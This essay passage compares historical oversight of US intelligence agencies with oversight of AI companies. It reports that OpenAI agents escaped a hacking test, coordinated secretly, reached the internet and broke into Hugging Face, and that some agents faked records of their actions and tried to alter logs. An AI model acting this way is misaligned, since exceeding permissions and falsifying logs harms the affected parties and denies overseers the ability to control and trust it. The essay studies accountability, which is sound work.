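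Presidents of both parties had used the agencies for political purposes. Franklin Roosevelt asked the FBI to file the names of people who had sent telegrams opposing his defence policy. Harry Truman received information about journalists' publishing plans, and Dwight Eisenhower received reports on Eleanor Roosevelt's contacts with foreign officials. Under John Kennedy the FBI tapped the phones of a congressional aide and a Washington law firm. Lyndon Johnson asked the FBI to check its files on the staff of his 1964 opponent, Barry Goldwater. Nixon authorised wiretaps that produced information about a Supreme Court justice.

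Brian Hochman, who co-edited a new edition of the committee's report, argues in the discussion with Feinberg and colleagues that the abuses came from directives at the top, not from agencies out of control. The Church Committee found evidence of both. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and the FBI signed a document for Nixon that correctly described mail opening as illegal but falsely claimed it had stopped. Nixon approved a proposal to resume it, then changed his mind five days later. The CIA, which had never stopped opening mail, kept doing so after he reversed his decision.

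The committee had the most difficulty establishing who was responsible for the plots to kill foreign leaders, which it described in an interim report in November 1975. It found at least eight CIA plots against Fidel Castro of Cuba between 1960 and 1965, some involving the Mafia. The CIA also sent poison to the Congo to kill Patrice Lumumba, the country's first prime minister, but his enemies there killed him before anyone used it.

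Plausible deniability is the practice of arranging a secret operation so that those responsible can credibly deny it if it becomes public. It began as a way to protect the United States from embarrassment abroad. The committee found that officials had extended it to shield presidents and their senior staff from responsibility for their own decisions. These officials used euphemisms, briefed their superiors vaguely and avoided putting approvals in writing.

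The Lumumba case shows how well this worked. An official who had taken notes at a National Security Council meeting in 1960 testified that Eisenhower had said something that sounded to him like an order to assassinate Lumumba. Others who had attended such meetings remembered no such order. The committee considered it reasonable to infer that Eisenhower had authorised the plot, but even with subpoenas and living witnesses, it could not make a firm finding because the testimony conflicted.

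### What made the inquiry work

The committee could issue subpoenas, and it had a staff of well over a hundred people to review the material it obtained. Over about 16 months it questioned hundreds of witnesses in private and held about 21 public hearings. The president could not dismiss its members, and the agencies could not choose its topics. Its inquiry into the CIA soon grew to cover the FBI and the NSA, an agency most Americans had never heard of.

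The White House could have fought a subpoena in court for longer than the committee expected to exist, so the senators negotiated over which documents they could read and on what terms. William Colby, Schlesinger's successor at the CIA, cooperated more than the White House liked, and President Gerald Ford replaced him before the inquiry ended. The committee helped its own case by withholding some names and budget figures from its report. Feinberg and colleagues credit it with avoiding leaks and with criticising both Democratic and Republican administrations.

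The committee could reconstruct what happened mainly because the agencies had written it down. It supported its account of the King campaign largely with the FBI's own memoranda, in which officials proposed operations, approved them and boasted of the results. One field office reported that its anonymous letter had "contributed very strongly" to the end of a marriage. But the records did not always show who was responsible. The committee warned that the person named at the foot of an FBI memo was often not its real author and might not even have known about it.

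The FBI tried to avoid leaving written evidence of its most plainly illegal work. It marked papers about burglaries "do not file" and expected field offices to destroy them. Some evidence survived anyway, including a 1966 memo from one senior FBI official to another, which the committee used as a source on the burglaries. The CIA was more thorough with MKUltra, its programme of drug experiments on people who had not consented. In 1973 it destroyed most of the programme's files, and much about the experiments remains unknown.

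The inquiry had less public support than its findings might suggest. Many Americans were tired of scandal after Watergate, and because Church ran for president in 1976, some saw the hearings as part of his campaign. The committee could publish its findings and recommend changes, but it could not order an end to a programme or punish anyone. Its members doubted that exposure alone would prevent further abuses, and they called for clear legal standards and continuing oversight. Congress later set up permanent intelligence committees and a court to approve national security surveillance.

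### The fight over documents in the House

The House of Representatives ran its own inquiry under Otis Pike, a Democrat from New York, and it went much worse. Pike's committee claimed the right to decide which secrets to publish. In September 1975 it released part of an intelligence assessment that included four words the CIA wanted to keep secret. In response, Ford stopped giving the committee classified documents, and the two sides spent weeks arguing over the terms for resuming access.

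The committee finished its report in January 1976, but the House voted not to publish it without the president's approval. Somebody leaked it, and the Village Voice, a New York newspaper, printed long extracts. A later edition appeared as the House Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (1976). The report opens with the committee's complaints about delays and restrictions.

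Pike's position was principled, since an overseer that needs permission to publish has given part of its power to the body it oversees. Church accepted more of the executive's conditions and obtained more documents. But his approach depended on an administration that, just after Watergate, preferred bargaining to confrontation, and it may not work against an organisation under no such pressure.

Ford had set up a third inquiry under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, but because the White House ran it, Congress and, in Hochman's view, the public expected it to leave things out.

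### Did the inquiry damage intelligence work?

In a doctoral thesis on the Church Committee, Townley examines complaints that it harmed the efficiency and safety of the intelligence services, was a witch hunt or a whitewash, and served Church's ambitions. The charge about safety became especially bitter in December 1975, when gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens. Ford's administration and its supporters blamed the climate that the investigations had created. A magazine hostile to the CIA and an Athens newspaper had named Welch, but the committee had not.

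The committee's defenders could also point out that much of the work it criticised had achieved little. Government auditors studied 17,528 FBI domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974. Only 1.3% led to a prosecution and conviction, and about 2% gave the FBI advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. The FBI objected that the figures left out investigations of groups, but the auditors replied that their sample of files on organisations showed generally similar results.

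These figures cannot show whether foreign sources or allied services became more reluctant to share secrets with the United States, which is the harder complaint to test. The Church Committee acknowledged that FBI informants had prevented bombings and an ambush of police officers, and it recommended keeping domestic intelligence but concentrating it on violence and foreign espionage instead of political opinions.

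An investigation of an AI company would raise a similar worry, because detailed evidence about how a model broke into a computer system could help criminals do the same. Investigators could fairly easily adopt the senators' practice of hearing witnesses in private and withholding some details.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best recent evidence of how outsiders learn what happens inside an AI company. OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking ability to find the test's answers, and there is no evidence that any executive wanted them to. Because this was not misuse by leaders, OpenAI had less to hide than a chief executive who had ordered a crime would.

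OpenAI (2026) named the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. According to OpenAI's August technical report, AI agents running on its models first left messages for one another in May, using a software store inside its network. By 26 May some of them had used the store to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After another alarm on 5 July, the company shut down the compromised software and resumed testing two days later. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

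The public knew none of this until Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. A week later it added that the agents had also used accounts at four other services and that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

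The August report was much fuller, and in it OpenAI admitted that earlier signals could have led to an earlier response. The company also let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. According to a letter Representative Greg Casar sent to OpenAI, the two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through the message board and that some 700 had taken part in the attack. The letter also lists the questions OpenAI had not answered (Casar 2026).

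OpenAI controlled what these investigators saw. Casar describes six days of supervised access to data that covered only 26 June to 13 July and did not include all of the models' output. Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing the New York Times, says they had only a single week of data. On either account, the investigators could not examine the agents' first messages in May or what the agents did in OpenAI's own network after 13 July. J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen had already identified part of this gap in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026), writing that the public particularly needed to know what happened after Hugging Face repelled the intrusion and before OpenAI discovered it.

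Outsiders soon found things the report had not covered. In early September, researchers described nearly 20,000 messages left on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. According to Blumenthal, the researchers believed OpenAI had learned of the activity by June and cut off the agents' access to the site. If they are right, the company knew about an incident on somebody else's property and kept quiet until others found it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) describes later reports of incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. Sam Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

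### What Congress asked for and what it received

On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing. On 10 August, in a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar (2026), 29 House members asked the company to release its logs and answer 23 questions by 24 August. They wanted to know when leaders had learned of the incident, who had assessed the models' risks, and how often internal models had exceeded their permissions in the past year.

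OpenAI replied on 31 August, mostly by pointing to material it had already published. It did not release the logs. According to Casar, it also did not say how often its models had reached the internet without authorisation, whether monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, as reported, or whether it had shared information about the incident with any government agency. He called the reply insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September.

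Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models, but by Representative Casar's account it did no better. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from his office, quotes his complaint that Anthropic had failed to release its logs and had not fully answered most of his questions.

On 9 September Senator Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had restricted the outside investigators and when its board's safety committee had learned of the breaches. The next day Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and sent 16 questions of his own. When reporters asked about Hawley's investigation, OpenAI's spokesman referred to the company's "extensive investigation" and detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).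 Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, where Chris Painter of METR called for more public disclosure about models and incidents, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026).

All of these letters were requests, and a company can choose to answer only part of a request. Members of Congress learned a great deal in two months compared with what Congress knew about the CIA before 1975. But almost all of it came from OpenAI's own account, from investigators working on OpenAI's terms, or from outsiders who happened to find traces of the agents on the open internet.

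### Who could compel an AI company to answer

Congress could conduct a Church-style inquiry into an AI company, and in some ways it would be easier. Congress can subpoena private companies. A chief executive cannot classify a document to keep it from a senator, or claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications from Congress. The company could argue that its records contain trade secrets, but a committee can protect those secrets by reading the records in private.

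The difficulty is getting a committee to act. The majority party generally controls subpoenas, and Casar and the others who signed the August letter were in the minority. House Democrats had to ask the Republican Speaker to arrange hearings. The Senate acted in 1975, after Watergate had made distrust of the executive respectable in both parties. A company on good terms with the president and the majority would probably have less to fear than the CIA did that year.

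State attorneys general can investigate AI companies without Congress's permission. On 3 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen others told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, warning that courts could penalise it for failing to do so if the matter led to a lawsuit. They also told the company not to punish employees who reported unlawful or harmful activities. Attorneys general can use consumer protection and privacy laws to demand documents, and people who sue a company can ask a court to make it hand over evidence. Either could obtain a chief executive's messages this way. But a lawsuit is limited to its own claims, while the Church Committee could follow its evidence from one agency to another.

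Each of these investigators needs a reason to begin. An investigation of Cole, the imaginary chief executive who has a model search legislators' chatbot conversations, would have to start with an employee, a leak or an accident, as the Senate's investigation did.

### The records an inquiry would need

To prove what Cole did, investigators would need a log of each instruction to the company's internal models, showing who gave it and which files the model opened. They would also need a record of every search of customers' conversations. The House members asked for this kind of evidence when they requested OpenAI's logs, the exact wording of the task and the models' written reasoning.

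AI might make plausible deniability harder in one respect, because a model usually receives its instructions as text, whereas an aide can act on an unwritten hint. But Cole could hint to the aide and let the aide write the instruction, so the inquiry would also need emails, messages and minutes showing what he knew and approved. OpenAI's account illustrates how hard it can be to establish what leaders knew. According to the account, the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July, although an internal team had noticed the activity in May. Outsiders could learn how far the warning travelled only from records made at the time. This is the sort of reason the attorneys general asked for staff complaints about safeguards.

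The conversations might not reveal a secret loyalty, so investigators who suspected one would need the model itself, its training data, and a history of who had changed either. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted its research prototype and restricted access to it, which suggests that a copy survives. Records of when staff switched safeguards off, and who agreed, would also matter.

Some of this evidence may be unreliable or may never be created. According to Casar, METR and Redwood found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter the logs. OpenAI has described its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable", and Blumenthal asked whether changes to the model's design would leave less of a record of what its agents do and why.

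An inquiry's success could depend on how long the company keeps its logs. The attorneys general sent their demand almost three months after the agents' first messages, and by then the company could have deleted older logs as a matter of routine. Nobody would send such a demand about Cole until somebody suspected him. The CIA opened mail for about 20 years before the public learned of it. A company that kept its logs for 90 days would have almost nothing to give an investigator who arrived that late.

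## Overseers who depend on being told: congressional committees and company boards

An investigation like the Church Committee's happens after the harm is done. Congress also wanted to hear about secret programmes while it could still influence them, so it gave the agencies a duty to inform, meaning they must report what they are doing without being asked. A company's board relies on a similar arrangement, because directors learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they supervise.

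### How the duty to inform grew

The first law of this kind covered only covert action. In December 1974, after press reports about CIA operations in Chile, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment. The amendment barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action unless the president had found it important to national security and reported it to the appropriate committees "in a timely fashion". This decision became known as a finding, and it weakened plausible deniability because a president who had made one could hardly deny knowing about the operation.

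By the late 1970s eight committees were entitled to these reports, and the executive branch complained that having so many readers would lead to leaks. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut the number to the two intelligence committees but extended the reporting duty to all intelligence activities, including significant ones that an agency was still planning. The agencies had to keep the committees "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress had used in its 1946 law on atomic energy.

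A third law, in 1991, required findings to be in writing and barred presidents from approving an operation retroactively. A finding must now reach the committees as soon as possible after the president approves it and before the operation begins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*.

None of these laws allows Congress to forbid a covert action. Senator Howard Baker secured a provision in the 1980 law to make that clear. The committees can cut off money, but this takes time. The CIA generally pays for a new operation from a reserve that Congress tops up once a year, and it can draw on this money without approval.

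### Briefing eight people instead of a committee

In 1980 President Jimmy Carter tried to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the intelligence committees beforehand. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, thought this showed distrust. He suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

Congress agreed that in extraordinary circumstances a president may limit notice of a covert action to the "Gang of Eight": the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The sponsors expected such limits to be rare and brief, and expected the eight to decide when to tell their colleagues under procedures the committees would write. But the committees' rules don't appear to contain any such procedures. According to members of Congress cited by the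 Congressional Research Service, the executive branch insisted on the procedures that do exist.

Critics say that members who receive these briefings cannot take notes, consult a lawyer or discuss what they hear with the rest of their committee. Senator Jay Rockefeller faced such limits in July 2003, when officials briefed him on a programme in which the NSA intercepted some Americans' international communications without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand because he could not share the information with a typist. His letter said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from the New York Times in December 2005.

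The administration may not have been entitled to restrict that briefing. In 2009 Dennis Blair, then awaiting confirmation as Director of National Intelligence, told senators that neither the surveillance programme nor the CIA's interrogation programme was a covert action, so neither qualified for a briefing limited to the Gang of Eight. Secrecy News noted that this appeared to conflict with a statement by Michael Hayden, a former CIA director. For sensitive work that isn't covert action, agencies often brief only the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees. These briefings are generally oral and rest on custom rather than statute (Rollins and Lange, *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications*, 2012).

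Defenders of restricted briefings reply that the eight are powerful enough to take an objection straight to the president, and this has sometimes worked. Time magazine reported in 2004 that the administration scaled back a secret plan to support favoured candidates in Iraq's election after Nancy Pelosi, the senior Democrat in the House, protested. But Pelosi could judge that plan without expert help, whereas Rockefeller would have needed an engineer and a lawyer to judge the programme he was briefed on.

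In 2009 the House intelligence committee tried to take the power to restrict briefings away from the president. The White House warned of a veto, so Congress settled for weaker requirements. Since 2010 the president has had to give written reasons for restricting a briefing. After 180 days, every member of the committees must receive either the finding or an explanation of why it remains restricted.

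### The loophole in Iran-Contra

One of the two secret operations in Iran-Contra supplied rebels in Nicaragua. Oliver North ran it from the White House. After he denied press reports about it in August 1986, the House intelligence committee dropped a formal demand for information.

The other operation was the sale of arms to Iran, which President Ronald Reagan hoped would help free American hostages in Lebanon. In January 1986 he signed a finding that authorised the sales and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. Nobody informed the committees or the Gang of Eight for about ten months, until the press exposed the sales. North's group had meanwhile diverted some of the proceeds to the Nicaraguan rebels. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, later testified that he had torn up an earlier finding meant to retroactively approve a shipment the CIA had already helped with.

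Reagan's lawyers argued that the silence was legal. The 1980 law let a president who gave no advance notice inform the committees later, "in a timely fashion". In December 1986 the Justice Department concluded that these words left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to do so. On that reading, an overseer could not show that a report was late until the secret was out.

The 1991 law closed part of this gap by banning unwritten and retroactive findings, but it kept the phrase "timely fashion". President George H. W. Bush said he would normally delay notice by no more than a few days, but claimed a constitutional right to wait longer. Prosecutors charged several officials with deceiving Congress, though pardons ended some of the cases.

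### The Senate study of CIA interrogation

The Senate intelligence committee's study of CIA detention and interrogation after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is the most detailed test of whether an agency's briefings were true. It began because the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. When the public learned of this in December 2007, committee staff started reading the written records instead. The committee voted 14 to 1 for a full review in March 2009.

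Staff examined more than six million pages over several years. The full study runs to about 6,700 pages and remains classified, but the committee published a summary of roughly 500 pages in December 2014. The summary identified 119 people whom the CIA had held, at least 26 of them wrongly by the agency's own standard. The CIA had subjected at least 39 of the 119 to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, which included waterboarding and prolonged sleep deprivation.

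The Senate intelligence committee concluded that the CIA had "actively avoided or impeded" congressional oversight of its interrogation programme. The agency first briefed the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees in September 2002, after interrogators had begun using coercive techniques. When Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee, asked for more information, CIA officials discussed by email how to get "off the hook on the cheap". They did not answer him before he left the committee in January 2003. The rest of the Senate committee did not hear about the techniques until 6 September 2006, hours before President George W. Bush announced the programme publicly.

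Fuller briefings were not necessarily more accurate. In April 2007 Hayden, by then director, gave the whole committee detailed testimony about the programme. An appendix to the study compares that testimony with the CIA's own records and finds many of his statements inaccurate. The staff also checked the 20 cases that the agency had most often presented as successes of the techniques, and found every claim wrong in some fundamental respect.

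These contradictions came to light only because the staff could read internal cables and emails. But the staff worked in a building the CIA provided, on computers the CIA had set up. The agency had agreed to stay out of the part of the network that held the staff's work. In January 2014 its director, John Brennan, told the committee's leaders that CIA personnel had searched that part of the network. The personnel suspected that the staff had obtained an internal CIA review, which supported some of the study's conclusions.

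Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, publicly accused the CIA of interfering with oversight. John Brennan, the CIA's director, dismissed the idea that the agency would hack the Senate. In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files. Brennan apologised, but a review board he had appointed recommended that nobody be punished.

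In a written response, the CIA acknowledged that it had been unprepared to run prisons and had made serious mistakes, especially early on. But it denied having systematically misled Congress, and it maintained that interrogations of detainees who had undergone the techniques produced useful intelligence. Republicans on the committee objected that the staff had interviewed none of the officials involved. A criminal investigation had made those interviews difficult, so the staff relied partly on transcripts from the inspector general's earlier work. The lack of interviews weakens the study's judgements about what officials intended more than its comparison of briefings with records.

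Those who attended the first briefings have also never agreed on what they were told. Pelosi, who attended one in 2002, recalled officials saying that they were not using waterboarding. Porter Goss, who attended the same briefing and later ran the CIA, wrote that members had understood what the agency was doing. The CIA's list of briefings was too unreliable to settle the dispute. It gave four dates for Graham, who kept meticulous notebooks, and the agency conceded that three of those briefings had not taken place.

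### A false answer in public

A committee can also receive accurate information in secret and then watch an official contradict it in public. On 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," then added, "Not wittingly." The NSA was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls.

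Wyden knew this because the intelligence committees had been told, so the duty to inform had worked to that extent. He had sent Clapper's office the question a day in advance, and afterwards his staff offered the office a chance to correct the answer, but it declined. The programme was classified, and although the Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say in debate, the Senate can punish or even expel a member who reveals secrets. Wyden had been warning since 2011 that the public would be shocked by how the government interpreted its surveillance powers, but he could not explain why.

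Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme through the press that June. Clapper first said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. He later called the answer "clearly erroneous" and said he had been thinking of a different programme. Nobody prosecuted him, and he stayed in office until January 2017.

### Why legislators ask so little

Few committee members have pressed as hard as Wyden. Zegart argues that Congress itself made the committees weak, and her figures on hearings and interest groups suggest that legislators face little pressure. Members gain few votes by mastering a subject they cannot discuss with voters. House rules limit how long most of them may serve on the intelligence committee, so many leave at about the time they have learned the work. The Senate dropped its limit in 2004.

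The intelligence committees have less financial leverage than they might because they only authorise spending. The appropriations committees provide the money, but they oversee so much else that they have little time for intelligence. An agency that dislikes a condition set by one committee can appeal to the other. According to Zegart, this arrangement survives partly because legislators are reluctant to give up power to one another. If this is right, better briefings alone would not make the committees much more effective.

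The United Kingdom arranges legislative oversight differently. Its Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members drawn from both houses of Parliament, and a 2013 law strengthened the committee's right to demand information. But the prime minister nominates the members and can remove sensitive material from their reports. The committee can generally examine an operation only after it has ended. Malik and colleagues found similar restrictions in several countries.

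The British committee investigated its own agencies' part in the treatment of detainees after 2001. In 2018 it reported 232 cases in which British officers had continued to supply questions or intelligence to allies after they knew or suspected mistreatment. The government had refused to let it question officers who had worked on the ground, and the committee ended its inquiry early. The Senate staff also interviewed no officials, but no one could stop them from continuing their inquiry by reading records.

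### Company boards as overseers

Unlike an intelligence committee, a company's board can dismiss the chief executive. In most other respects their positions are similar. Directors usually work part-time and meet a few times a year, and management prepares most of what they read. They also owe the company confidentiality, so a director who learns something alarming cannot simply tell the press.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said that his lack of candour had hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities, but it published no examples. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

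The directors kept their plan to dismiss Altman from almost everyone. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only member of management who knew in advance. The board made her interim chief executive and replaced her two days later. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, then offered jobs to Altman and the staff. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that the directors lacked "the competence to oversee OpenAI". Of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only Adam D'Angelo remained on the new board.

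The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI announced the outcome in March 2024 but published only a summary. The firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman regained his seat on the board. Without the full findings, outsiders cannot tell whether he had misled the directors or how seriously.

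In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He confirmed writing a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would make the problems disappear.

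Sutskever also testified that most of his evidence had come from Murati, and that he had not checked some of her accounts with the people they concerned. Murati's name is first on the employees' letter, and Sutskever signed it too. A deposition in a hostile lawsuit gives only one side, but it suggests that the board knew little beyond what executives chose to tell it. When the two executives changed sides, the board had no independent evidence to defend its decision.

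### OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman among its first members. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until its safety concerns are resolved.

When the company restructured in October 2025, it put those powers into agreements with two states, including the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow, according to Delaware News (2025). On safety and security questions, directors of the commercial company must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the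 restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions the two attorneys general obtained.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts mainly by choosing directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust has five seats, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In July 2026 it filled one with Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Anthropic (2026) called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" when it announced the appointment.

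Both bodies can begin work without the chief executive's permission, but it is less certain what they would see. The OpenAI committee can review the company's safety and security practices for developing and deploying models, but that review need not include a search of one executive's requests to a model. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the duty to inform Congress. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business.

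*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026), gives two examples of events that require notice: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Neither would cover an executive who used a model without transferring it.

The two bodies are only partly independent. OpenAI's committee is part of the foundation's board, on which Altman also sat when the company restructured. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, which reduces his conflict of interest. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings only as a non-voting observer, according to Stokel-Walker.

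Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but the founders helped choose the first trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". If Mowshowitz reads the prospectus correctly, the founders and employees could together overrule the trustees.

OpenAI's committee has the clearer power to stop something, because it can overrule Altman's decision to release a model. But blocking a release does nothing about a model the company never meant to release, such as the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The committee can also require other safety measures, and this power might cover internal use, though nobody outside the company has seen it used that way.

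The trust can replace directors, but that is a slow way to stop a particular act. It can also block important decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. The article appeared shortly before Anthropic filed its prospectus and described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Frazier saw no explicit rule in the prospectus giving the board the final decision on releasing a dangerous model.

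Neither body has to tell the public much. TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that the chair of OpenAI's committee had not commented publicly on that year's safety incidents. Christiano, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is sensible advice, but outsiders cannot verify how a chief executive uses internal models.

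The two companies' directors also differ in expertise. OpenAI's committee includes two AI researchers. In October 2026, the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. They may govern companies very well, but they would need help to interpret a log of an AI agent's actions. Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors.

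### What a board could learn about Cole

Suppose Cole, the imaginary chief executive, has a well-meaning board but doesn't tell it about his searches of legislators' conversations. His staff write the board's papers, which cover revenue, new models and safety tests. The outside financial auditor checks the accounts, which the searches hardly affect. An automated monitor might flag the searches, but the alert would go to a security team whose managers report to Cole.

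The directors would have the legal right to find out. In Delaware, where OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both incorporated, a director may inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. A director who suspected Cole could therefore demand the logs, but one who suspected nothing would have no reason to. If that director asked only whether the company respects its users' privacy, they might get a false denial like the one Clapper gave Wyden.

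Delaware's courts do expect boards to set up ways of hearing bad news. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. For years, managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board's minutes contained no sign that anyone had told the directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to proceed because the board appeared to have made no effort to create a system for monitoring food safety. An AI company's board that had never asked for reports on internal use of its models might face a similar claim. But a board that sets up a reporting system in good faith will usually meet the court's standard, even if the reports leave Cole out.

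A better rule would remove Cole from the chain. The company could require its security staff to notify a board committee within 72 hours whenever an executive, or anyone acting for one, searched customers' conversations. The deadline is the one Malik and colleagues propose for autonomous weapons, and it is more precise than "a timely fashion". The notice would have to go to the whole committee, because notifying only the chair would recreate the Gang of Eight, and at a company like Anthropic the chair might be a relative of the person under suspicion. The committee would also need its own technical staff so that its members would not be in Rockefeller's position. The board committees promised in the White House accord could do this work, although the accord was written with misbehaving models in mind.

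Cole could still evade the rule by disguising a search as a test of product quality, or by ordering the security staff to keep quiet. But he would need other people's help, and each of them would know that a report was missing. If the notices did arrive, the directors would have dated records to show employees before asking them to accept his dismissal. OpenAI's directors showed their staff no such records in 2023.

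## Inspectors general and the meaning of independence

A board would be more likely to catch Cole, the imaginary chief executive who searches legislators' conversations, if the company employed someone to look for misconduct and report it to the directors. In US agencies, inspectors general do this job and report to both the agency's head and Congress.

Because inspectors general work for the organisations they investigate, they are useful only if they are independent of the people in charge. Independence has six parts:

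1. Appointment: someone other than the boss chooses the inspector.
2. Removal: the boss cannot dismiss the inspector.
3. Budget: the boss cannot quietly starve the office of money.
4. Records: the inspector can read files without asking the boss for them.
5. Testimony: witnesses have to answer the inspector's questions.
6. Reporting: the findings reach someone who can act on them, even if the boss objects.

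### The CIA's early inspectors

The CIA had an inspector general from the early 1950s, but no law protected the post. The director chose the inspector, could dismiss him and decided who read his reports. These inspectors still uncovered serious wrongdoing. In 1963 one found that the CIA's MKUltra programme was testing drugs on people without their knowledge, and his objections led the agency to suspend those tests. *An Attack on Inspector General Signals Something Much Bigger*, published by War on the Rocks, argues that inspectors have corrected intelligence abuses. Its examples include Operation CHAOS, which kept files on 14 members of Congress.

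But the findings rarely left the agency. The public did not learn of MKUltra until the 1970s. In 1967 the inspector's staff wrote a detailed account of the plots to kill Fidel Castro, gave the only copy to the director, Richard Helms, and destroyed their notes.

Iran-Contra persuaded Congress that the arrangement was too weak. The CIA's inspector had examined the agency's part in the affair, but the congressional investigators concluded in 1987 that his office lacked the staff, resources and tenacity to find important facts that other inquiries found. They recommended an inspector whose post was established by law and who was confirmed by the Senate. The Inspector General Act of 1978 had already created such posts elsewhere in the government, but Congress had left out the CIA. Congress passed a separate law for the agency in 1989.

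### What the two laws guarantee

Under both laws, the president nominates the inspector and the Senate confirms the choice, and politics is not supposed to play a part. The CIA's inspector must have experience in foreign intelligence, which helps with the work but favours people from the profession. Neither law prevents a president from leaving the post empty, and the CIA had no confirmed inspector general from early 2015 until 2021.

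The laws differ most on whether the head of an agency can stop an inquiry. Under the Inspector General Act, now part of *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, the head of a department supervises the inspector general but may not block an audit, investigation or subpoena. The CIA's own law, in *Title 50*, lets the director block them to protect "vital national security interests". The director must then send the reasons to the two intelligence committees within seven days, and the inspector general may send the committees comments.

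The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* gives the Secretary of Defense similar authority over the department's inspector general in inquiries that require access to intelligence. The NSA is part of that department, so this authority covers much of what an outsider would most want investigated there.

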